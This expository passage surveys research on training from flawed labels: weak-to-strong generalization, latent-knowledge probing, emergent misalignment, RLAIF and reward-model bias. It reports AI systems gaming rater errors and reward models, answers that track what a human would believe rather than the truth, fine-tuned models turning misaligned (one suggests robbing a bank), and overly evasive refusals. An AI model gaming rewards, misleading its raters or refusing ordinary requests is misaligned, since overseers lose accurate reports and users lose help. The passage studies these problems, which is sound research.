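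Many labelers do well on easy examples and badly on hard ones. A developer could train only on the easy examples, but the model may then fail to improve on the hardest ones, even if every label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles below a certain difficulty rating, such as 1200. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

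### Splitting the labeler's error in two

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a rule for how much a student gains. It applies to models that predict a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. They measure the distance between two models, or between a model and the target, by the average squared difference between their answers. Under certain conditions:

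student's error ≤ labeler's error − disagreement between student and labeler

If the labeler's average squared error is 25 and the student's answers differ from the labeler's by an average of 9, the student's error is at most 16.

The proof treats each possible set of answers as a point in space and uses Pythagoras's theorem. The student can reach only some points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the labeler. The proof assumes that the target is also reachable and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set.

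The angle at the student between the line to the labeler and the line to the target is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the student could get closer to the labeler by moving a little toward the target, so it wouldn't be at the closest point. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from labeler to target is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. In the example, the distance from labeler to target is 5, and the other two are 3 and 4.

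If the student is a linear model on fixed features, the rule becomes exact. The labeler's answers equal the target plus an error, and the imitable part of that error is the part that a weighted sum of the student's features can produce. The student copies all of that part and none of the rest. The disagreement between student and labeler measures how much of the error was not imitable.

A student that has all of the labeler's features can reproduce every answer the labeler gives, so the two never disagree and the student gains nothing over the labeler. The SciQ students had all of their labeler's features, and they gained very little. However, their task was multiple-choice science questions turned into yes-or-no labels, and the theorem does not cover yes-or-no tasks.

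Charikar and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data and on three datasets of molecular properties, and in both cases the gain was close to the disagreement. They also used the rule to choose among students trained by different labelers, picking the one with the smallest value of labeler's error minus disagreement. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this method picked the best of eight students. That student's error was 1.07, above the 0.90 that the simple rule would allow. The simple rule assumes unlimited data and a student that can match the target exactly, and the researchers prove a looser version for students that fall short of this. Choosing a student this way also requires some correct answers, because the developer must know the labeler's true error.

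A student that disagrees with its labeler has not necessarily improved on it. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the one with better features did the labeling, more disagreement meant a larger loss of accuracy. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both models very little data for learning features, because the larger network, which was the student, learned worse features than the smaller one.

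### Where a student's advantage can come from

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes simple models and finds three ways a student can outperform its labeler.

A student can correct some of the errors of a labeler that fitted its training data too closely. In ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, a labeler with too small a penalty fits random noise in its training data and passes that noise on in its labels. A student with a suitable penalty can remove some of the noise.

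The labeler's best penalty is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of training examples. For example, it is 0.25 with 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1. If the labeler's penalty is at least as large as its best value, a student of the same kind can never beat the labeler. If the labeler's penalty is smaller, a student with more examples than features can always beat the labeler by using a small enough penalty. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

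Better features can also give the student an advantage. If earlier training gave the student a feature direction that roughly matches the target, the penalty restricts the student less along that direction than along others, so it learns the useful part of the labels more easily than the errors. This benefit grows with the square of the correlation between the learned direction and the target. The student can beat even a labeler that used the best possible penalty, but only if the match is strong enough.

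Finally, the labeler and the student can know different things. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires vocabulary and grammar, which are fairly easy to learn but specific to the language, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful in any language. A small labeler can learn the vocabulary and grammar and teach them to a student that can already reason.

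They prove this for a network that takes a single training step on the labels. The student learns the easy part and keeps the hard part. They note that too much training on the labeler's output could make the student forget the hard part, which fits the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. They also cite Medvedev and colleagues (2025), who showed that in a simple kind of network, a student much larger than its labeler must stop training early to outperform it.

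In all of these cases, the labeler is wrong because it lacks data or ability. Labels can also be wrong because of a labeling convention. For example, radiologists sometimes deliberately leave a long-standing enlarged heart out of a report, and a student with better features might predict that omission more accurately.

### Yudkowsky's argument about human raters

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that systematic errors in human feedback could make advanced AI deadly. The argument is item 20 in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect attempts at AI alignment to fail, which appears on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. It can be set out in four steps:

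1. People who rate an AI system's behavior make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The best way to predict their ratings is therefore to predict the errors too.
3. A system that learns the ratings faithfully learns something different from what people want.
4. If the system then seeks the highest possible rating, it will favor situations in which people give high ratings by mistake.

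Yudkowsky concludes that a system that did both perfectly would kill the people rating it.

The first step is an empirical claim, and radiologists' omissions from their reports show that experts can err in regular ways. The second step matches the theory of a perfect learner, as long as the system can tell from each example when an error is likely. The third follows if the system learns faithfully, but the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments trained on labels with systematic errors and still ended up closer to the truth than the labeler. The fourth depends on how hard the system searches for high ratings, which none of these experiments tested because the students only answered fixed questions.

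How much the argument applies to real systems therefore depends partly on how closely they approach faithful learning as they become more capable. In the language experiments, larger students shared fewer errors with their labelers, which suggests more capable systems might move away from faithful learning. But the tests with easily copied errors suggest capable students can also learn a labeler almost perfectly.

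### The dispute over copied errors

This disagreement came up in the discussion of Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional dialogue between Simplicia, an optimist about AI alignment, and Doomimir, a pessimist. Simplicia cites the finding by Rolnick and colleagues that networks can learn digits from data with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased human ratings wouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of a catastrophe.

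In the comments, one reader cited the same experiment against Yudkowsky's argument, noting that networks still performed well even when the errors favored easily confused digits. Another, probably the alignment researcher John Wentworth, replied that no wrong label had been more common than the correct one, and that accuracy dropped to about 50% when a wrong label was as common as the correct one. If raters usually choose the wrong answer in some recognizable kind of case, a network should learn the wrong answer for those cases.

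The first commenter objected that regular errors should have reduced accuracy steadily as they became more frequent. The reply was that accuracy depends only on the network's top answer, which stays right as long as the correct label is the most common one. Another reader noted that accuracy fell somewhat earlier than this explanation predicts, perhaps because the network had too little data. The digit experiment gives little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's argument, because it did not include a recognizable group of images with mostly wrong labels.

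The commenters also disagreed about Burns and colleagues' results. The commenter who was probably Wentworth read approximate numbers off the paper's graphs for the language questions, choosing a student of middling size:

| Labeler's answer | Share of questions | Student wrong | Student's errors, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

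By this estimate, the student was wrong on 34% of questions, and the student and the labeler were both wrong on 28%. The commenter attributed all of these shared errors to copying and concluded that copying was already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

Another commenter replied that this would be true only if the student could otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly. Some questions are hard for every model, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes even when both train on correct labels. This is clearest when the labeler and student are the same size. They make most of the same errors, but the student would have been only about as good as the labeler even with correct labels, so copying explains almost none of its errors.

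The 28 points show where the student's errors are, but not what caused them. To find the cause, we need the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels, which is the ceiling in the PGR formula. If that student were wrong on 15% of questions, the faulty labels would account for 19 of the 34 points, and PGR would be 24%. If it were wrong on 30%, they would account for only 4 points. The original estimate is therefore probably too high, but this doesn't show that copying is rare. Burns and colleagues give better evidence that copying matters, because their students lost accuracy as training continued and recovered some of it with the confidence loss.

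The commenter who had cited the digit experiment pointed out that larger students repeated fewer of the labeler's mistakes. Copying therefore did not get steadily worse with size in these experiments, but the larger students may not be resisting copying, since they would make fewer mistakes of their own on those questions anyway. The commenter also narrowed the original claim, saying that labeling mistakes would still cause real problems but were not, on this evidence, an obvious cause of disaster.

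A further comment suggested that larger students need not get worse if developers stop training at the right time. How well this works depends on whether a larger student's size does more to speed up learning the task or learning the labeler's errors. If it speeds up learning the errors more, developers would have to stop training earlier as students get larger, and performance could level off or fall. Developers would also need reliable labels on a similar task to know when to stop.

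The commenter who had questioned the 28 points thought the appendix on easily copied errors was the best reason to doubt that the main results apply to human feedback. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern. Their students had not trained to imitate small language models, so they may have had few features that predicted a small model's mistakes. Future models will probably have trained on huge amounts of human writing and be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. They could then copy human errors much more easily than the students copied errors in these experiments.

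## What the model represents inside

Burns and colleagues used student models' answers to measure copying, but models that give the same answers can differ internally. Suppose two X-ray models both call enlarged hearts normal whenever the patient has a breathing tube. One may still compute the heart's width correctly in an intermediate layer, while the other has lost that information. Retraining the last layer on some correct labels could repair only the model that still computes the width.

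### Three meanings of a learned error

The statement that a model "learned the labeler's error as a concept" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

- The model's outputs follow the labeler's rule. To show this, researchers need new examples on which the labeler errs, and the model must make the same errors.
- The model's activations carry the labeler's verdict as something distinct from the truth. Researchers must be able to read both from the activations, and to tell them apart.
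- The model no longer represents the truth. A thorough search for the truth must fail in every layer, although the same search succeeds in a similar model trained on correct labels.

The usual tool for such a search is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many examples, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to them without changing the model's weights. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is in the activations. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

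Sometimes a model's outputs alone show that it has kept some correct information. For example, the X-ray model that usually ranked enlarged central chests below normal ones still carried information about their size.

### Testing where the labeler is wrong

Suppose 1,000 X-rays each have a recorded label and a reliable check of the heart's size. The last two columns show what a perfect probe for the target and a perfect probe for the labeler's verdict would each predict.

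| Heart | Recorded label | X-rays | Probe for the target | Probe for the labeler's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | Enlarged | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Enlarged | Normal | 80 | Yes | No |
| Normal | Enlarged | 40 | No | Yes |
| Normal | Normal | 760 | No | No |

The two probes agree on 880 X-rays. Only the other 120, where the recorded label and the target differ, can tell them apart.

Developers often have only recorded labels, so they train a probe on some of them and test it on others. On that test, the probe for the labeler's output scores 100%, and the probe for whether the heart is actually enlarged scores 88%. A developer would conclude that the first probe had found the model's concept of an enlarged heart, although it misses 80 of the 200 enlarged hearts. Testing only on easy cases that the labeler gets right wouldn't expose the mistake, because both probes score 100% on them.

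*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains probes on labels that mark some correct answers as incorrect, along with every answer the grading program couldn't parse. A probe could therefore lower its loss by detecting unusual formatting. Fixing the labels of the wrongly marked correct answers had little effect, though. The most affected result, a miss rate, changed from 0.797 to 0.779.

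Even a probe that predicts the labeler's output in all four groups doesn't prove that the model has a separate feature for that output. If the labeler misses enlarged hearts on films with tubes, a linear probe can predict its labels by subtracting a feature for tubes from a feature for heart size. That would work in any model that detects both, including one trained on flawless labels. Researchers can check for this by running the same kind of probe on a model trained on flawless labels. They can also try steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes as expected.

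### Reporting the facts or predicting the label

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem in an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what a security camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture, the model has to work out that someone will tamper with the camera, so this information must be somewhere in its activations.

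The researchers want to train an extra output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch the videos and supply the training answers. At least two kinds of reporter could fit those answers:

- A direct translator converts the model's internal information about the room into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would answer.

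If people answer every training question correctly, both reporters have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on which is easier to find. The human simulator could be simpler, especially if the model represents the world very differently from a person. The two reporters will disagree when someone later tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect.

If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues note that it could copy any systematic error. They mostly set this problem aside because training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data. They also expect that developers could tolerate a few mistakes if training already favored the direct translator. For instance, a reporter that needed only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well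 below one in 10,000.

A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could also get this reward by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary without tracking what happened in the room.

### Language models trained to be wrong for Bob

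Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors only when a particular name appeared in the prompt. They made 96 of these "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The training answers were correct when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a false rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so "38 + 21 = 69" counts as true. In another dataset, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero.

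The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are normally the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. The researchers distinguished the two using questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe tracks the correct answer, and 0 means it tracks Bob's.

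The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores, but this varied from 92% for review sentiment to 40% for science questions.

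Probes trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts did almost as well as probes trained on Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867), so the models had learned to output Bob's errors while still representing the correct answers. Probes trained on Bob's labels also didn't switch to matching the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts, which suggests that the activations also represented Bob's answer separately.

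Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. A researcher who probed only the later layers could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the truth.

Training favored keeping both answers in these models, because it included correct answers for Alice and a name that showed which rule applied. An X-ray model trained on report labels gets no correct labels for the hearts that the reports omit. The language models had also learned a lot before fine-tuning, and most of the experiments adjusted only a small set of added weights. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, the best method's recovery in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%.

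### Searching without labels

If flawed labels can mislead a probe, one alternative is to use no labels at all. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does this by turning each question into a pair of statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, and training minimizes this loss, summed over the questions:

loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is zero when either probability is zero, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few features other than the model's knowledge would behave this way.

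Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach the minimum loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. The labeler's verdict is one such property. If the probe sets p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 whenever the labeler would output yes, and reverses them whenever it would output no, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, however often the labeler is wrong.

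The researchers then tested such methods by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews and running them through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS and two other methods that use no labels fell to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on whether the review was positive. The two other methods detected the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. When the prompts gave the opinion of a character called Alice, all three methods predicted her opinion better than the sentiment of the review.

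Another experiment is closer to a systematic labeling error. In the prompts, Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she always answered incorrectly when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly remained accurate.

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained information about the truth. But nothing in the methods that used no labels favored the truth over another prominent feature. Mallen and colleagues saw the same weakness in CCS, which recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when they trained it on all the prompts, including Bob's.

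### When information is present but unused

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes on the same activations to predict the first digit of a model's own answer and the first digit of the correct one. Both kinds were more than 90% accurate. The two digits are the same whenever the model is right, so the strongest evidence comes from the sums it gets wrong. The researchers also considered whether the probes might be doing the addition themselves. If so, the probes should have succeeded wherever the two numbers being added were readable, but they found the correct answer only in deeper layers.

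A probe can also seem to reveal hidden knowledge when the model's cutoff is simply in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the apparent hidden knowledge was already visible in the model's output scores. Moving the cutoff closed most of the gap without access to the activations. Probes added only 0.008 to 0.076 of AUROC beyond what adjusting the outputs could achieve. A labeler that misses more cases than it wrongly adds can shift a model's cutoff in the same way, so it makes sense to check the scores before looking for a hidden concept.

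Detecting the correct answer in a model's activations doesn't guarantee a way to correct the model's output. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), linear probes on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of up to 0.98, but the model's answers missed 79 hazardous cases. Steering the model toward correct detection fixed 5 of the 79 and broke 5 of 65 correct answers. Steering in a random direction at the same strength fixed 7 and broke 7. Steering toward correct detection ten times as strongly fixed only 19 of the 79 and broke 4 correct answers.

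### Whether wrong labels erase the truth

Image networks trained on wrong labels can produce wrong outputs while their earlier layers retain much of the information about the true categories. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks that had memorized wrong labels and extracted the true categories from their hidden layers without changing any weights. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) studied networks trained on digits and small photographs, and its results suggest that label noise mainly degrades the last layer.

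*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) found that wrong labels also damaged the representations in the hidden layers. The researchers randomly changed 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels on a set of small photographs. In the deepest group of layers, nearly all the mislabeled photographs had activations closer to those typical of the wrong category than to those typical of the correct one. Average probe accuracy across the layers fell as the share of wrong labels rose.

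These results are compatible because activations can move toward the wrong category and still differ enough from those of its real members for a probe to recover the correct category. But a network has to memorize random errors one by one, and learning a systematic error could change its hidden layers differently.

### Features that grow after training on wrong answers

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features that change when a language model trains on wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each set containing either bad advice in one field or insecure code. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, a model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to get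 money.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This second network breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers compared 2.1 million directions before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased most on 44 test prompts, and steered the model with each. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

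The strongest feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such a persona because the persona makes all the wrong training answers more likely at once. A model can therefore learn something much broader than the errors in its training data.

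The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, so the feature doesn't simply represent wrong answers. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment. This suggests that the bad training had mostly changed which behavior the model favored, though the experiment didn't test whether the correct answers had stayed in the model's activations.

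Later work supports the idea that such features exist before a model is trained on bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant directions from models that had not yet been trained on that data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web pages that best matched these features often contained stories about villains and domination.

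Training on false facts can also leave traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained models on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false claim, such as bad tips for baking a cake, and found signs of the topic. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the signs, which could make a labeler's errors harder to detect in a large, varied training set.

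These experiments used deliberately false material. A report labeler, by contrast, is right about most X-rays, and an omitted heart finding doesn't suggest a malicious character. Training on the labeler's errors may therefore strengthen quite different features in the model, or none that stand out.

### Looking inside chest X-ray models

Several groups have applied sparse autoencoders to chest X-ray models, but their methods could mistake a reporting habit for a medical finding. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and reports, and matched its features to findings by how strongly each feature correlated with CheXpert's labels. If one feature tracked whether the heart was enlarged and another tracked whether CheXpert labeled it as enlarged, the second would correlate better with the labels.

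The researchers also had MedGemma, a medical AI model, name features based on the images that activated them most. Some of the names combine a disease with equipment, such as a collapsed lung "and multiple lines/tubes in place". These features could reflect a learned shortcut, but very ill patients often have both.

In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) used a language model to name each feature based on the reports for the images that activated that feature most strongly. A feature for enlarged hearts could get the wrong name if those reports rarely mention the heart.

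In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) report the closest evidence of a reporting convention inside a model. In MAIRA-2, a model that writes X-ray reports, they found a feature for describing findings without comparing them to earlier images. In one example, steering with this feature changed the description of the outline of the heart and central chest from "unchanged" to "unremarkable". A labeler could give the two reports different labels even though the X-ray was the same.

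Steering MAIRA-2 was unreliable overall and usually changed other parts of the report. The model also has to represent reporting style because it writes reports, whereas a classifier that only outputs a probability for each finding does not have to.

A search found no studies that looked for reporting conventions inside a classifier trained on report labels. The claim that these classifiers learn such conventions is therefore based only on their outputs.

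Researchers could run a first test on the 500 CheXpert studies that radiologists labeled from both the image and the report. For enlarged hearts, the two labels contradict each other in 116 of these studies. Researchers could train one probe on the image labels and another on the report labels, holding out each study in turn, and compare the probes on those 116 cases. Doing this in one network trained on report labels and another trained on radiologists' image labels could show whether the report labels had made the reporting convention easier to decode from the network or the heart's true size harder to decode.

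## AI judges as labelers

Developers also train chatbots on automated labels, often an AI judge's choices between two answers to the same request. The intended target Y is the better answer by the developers' standards, and the recorded label Ỹ is the answer the judge chose.

### How picks become rewards

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced this kind of training at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They wanted a chatbot that would handle harmful requests well without paying people to label harmful answers. As part of what they called a constitution, they wrote 16 principles for revising answers and another 16 for comparing them. Training had five steps:

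1. A language model criticized and revised its own harmful answers in light of the principles for revision. Another model trained on the revised answers.
2. That second model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.
3. A judge, also a language model, read each pair along with one randomly chosen principle for comparison, and picked an answer. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
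4. The researchers fitted a reward model to these picks and to 135,296 human picks about helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the model from step 1 to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make all the choices.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into the chance that the judge picks A:

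P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores, each option has a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that best balances the two follows a simple rule:

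new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(score/β)

If β is 0.5, a one-point advantage makes an answer about seven times as common relative to its rival as it was before training.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's 73% of the time. The RLAIF and RLHF models tied when compared directly. Evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless on prompts that tested for harmful replies, compared with 76% of the RLHF model's. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

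They also found that the order of the answers affected which one the judge picked, especially when the judge was a smaller model. To reduce this systematic error, they showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. This works because developers can reverse the order without changing the answers. Most other properties, such as length, are harder to change while keeping quality the same.

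### AI feedback in 2026

The price gap has grown since then. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated 2026), a human comparison now costs about $1 or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. The book calls RLAIF a default method for training chatbots, but notes that companies still regard human data as a major advantage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), training after the initial text-prediction stage aims at the values in Claude's constitution, and crowd workers still select preferred answers.

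AI judges now do more than compare two answers. When a request has no single correct answer, a language model can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a judge can score each answer against it. If a user asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric might check that there are exactly five and that each comes from a different culture. The coding company Cursor had a judge look for common bugs in its model's work and insert hints, then trained the model to act as it would with the hints.

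As a rule of thumb, the textbook describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data as "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that AI judges tend to make fewer random errors but more systematic ones than people do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI model does, and raises the question of how the judge's bias affects later training.

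Human labelers can also be systematically wrong. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers chose the more harmless of two answers, a standard that favors refusals such as "I can't answer that." The chatbots trained on their choices were often evasive. Bai and colleagues wanted their new model to explain its objections instead.

### Why a pick doesn't reveal its reason

A preference label records which answer the judge picked, but not why. If better answers also tend to be longer, a judge that prefers good answers and one that prefers long answers could produce the same labels.

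Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, and the better answer is also the longer one in 90% of them.

| Pairs | Number | Judge picks the better answer | Judge picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Better answer is shorter | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 895 | 915 |

The judge picks the better answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 91.5%, so length predicts its labels better than quality does. In the first 900 pairs, the better answer is also the longer one, so those pairs can't show whether the judge follows quality or length. Only the other 100 pairs, in which the better answer is shorter, provide evidence of which it follows.

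A reward model fitted to these picks will reward both properties. Let a be the number of points it gives for being the better answer and b the number it gives for being the longer one. In the first row the better answer leads by a + b points, and in the second by a − b. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives:

a + b = ln(855/45) ≈ 2.94

a − b = ln(40/60) ≈ −0.41

Solving these gives a ≈ 1.27 and b ≈ 1.67, so length earns more than quality.

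A reward model can also learn to favor length from a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better 90% of the time, and the reward model can identify the better answer from its content only 80% of the time, with errors that don't depend on length. When the content seems to favor the short answer, the odds that the short answer is better are (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.44, or a 31% chance. The judge therefore probably picked the long answer, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

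That prediction works as long as length and quality go together, but reinforcement learning can separate them, because a policy can easily make answers longer without making them better. If long and short answers are equally good and the policy starts out writing them equally often, then with the 1.67 points from the example and β at 0.5, it would end up writing long ones 97% of the time.

A similar cause may explain why the models that Bai and colleagues trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Kind answers probably won many comparisons, and a kind phrase is easy to add.

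### A harmless word that spread to every answer

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created an extreme case of this confounding. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either good answers that included the word "AI" or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the highest-ranked answer to each prompt with the lowest-ranked. Only the higher-ranked answer contained "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the lower-ranked one did in 0.12%.

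When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 picked the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model fitted to its rankings gave the answer with "AI" the higher score in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%. People who ranked answers in the same way produced a similar imbalance, so the judge's rankings were not the problem.

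The word "AI" became more frequent because it was connected with answer quality. The researchers trained other versions of the starting model and selected the highest-scoring of 16 answers to each prompt. Selection raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33% when answers containing it were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when they were no better.

Part of the increase came from the policy, not the reward model. The policy used the word "AI" in its good answers, so any reward model that recognized quality would indirectly favor the word. The researchers confirmed this with four independently trained reward models. When the content was similar, these models scored answers without the word higher, but using them to choose the best of several answers still increased the word's frequency.

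To test the biased reward signal more fairly, Hahm and colleagues also trained two ordinary models in which the word had no connection with quality. They used reward models fitted to the same skewed comparisons. The word's frequency rose from 10% to 21.4% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other, so the biased comparisons had an effect of their own, but it was much smaller than the jump to 100%. The researchers built the link between the word and quality deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces links this strong.

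### Intended and unintended features in a reward model

In real comparisons, many features correlate with quality at once. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each one affects a reward model's scores, using a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 answer pairs. People chose the better answer in each pair, but developers fit reward models to human and AI choices in the same way.

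The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended targets. The other 17, which they called spoiler features, included eloquence and positive tone. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to the score if the others stay the same. They compared a reward model trained on this dataset with an earlier version that was not.

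| Feature | Points before training on the dataset | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Training on the picks therefore had the intended effect on both features. But eloquence still added 0.81 points, more than a third as many as harmlessness. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model therefore predicts a 69% chance that the eloquent answer wins when everything else is equal. Some of this effect may be justified, since eloquent answers could be better in ways the two intended features don't capture.

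The trained reward model still gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of pairs. Some of those disagreements may be human errors. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference between the answers, it agreed with people on 86% of those where both versions of the reward model also agreed with them, but on only 34% of those where both versions disagreed with them. The people may have been mistaken in those cases, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias.

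Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword a sample of the texts while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human picks fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in how positive a text sounded had a significant effect. Such changes would not affect a reward model that scored only helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Penalizing length can create overconfidence

If a reward model favors long answers, one obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in an answer. They trained four models with each penalty.

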